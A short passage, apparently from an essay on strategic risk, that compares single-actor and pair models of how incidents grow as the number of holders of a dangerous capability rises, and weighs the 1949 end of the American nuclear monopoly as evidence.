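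Serious incidents, such as attacks that defenders stop just in time, could help show which model is right. If the count doubled from 10 to 20, the number of incidents would double under the single-actor model and rise to about four times as many under the pair model. If incidents increased but less than doubled, that would suggest holders were becoming more cautious. Only a fall in total incidents would suggest the higher count had made the world safer. Analysts would have to allow for better detection and changes in defences.

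Evidence about a lone holder will be harder to get. The American nuclear monopoly ended in 1949 without an attack on the Soviet Union, but one government's restraint over four years is weak evidence of how another would behave with a larger and longer-lasting advantage.
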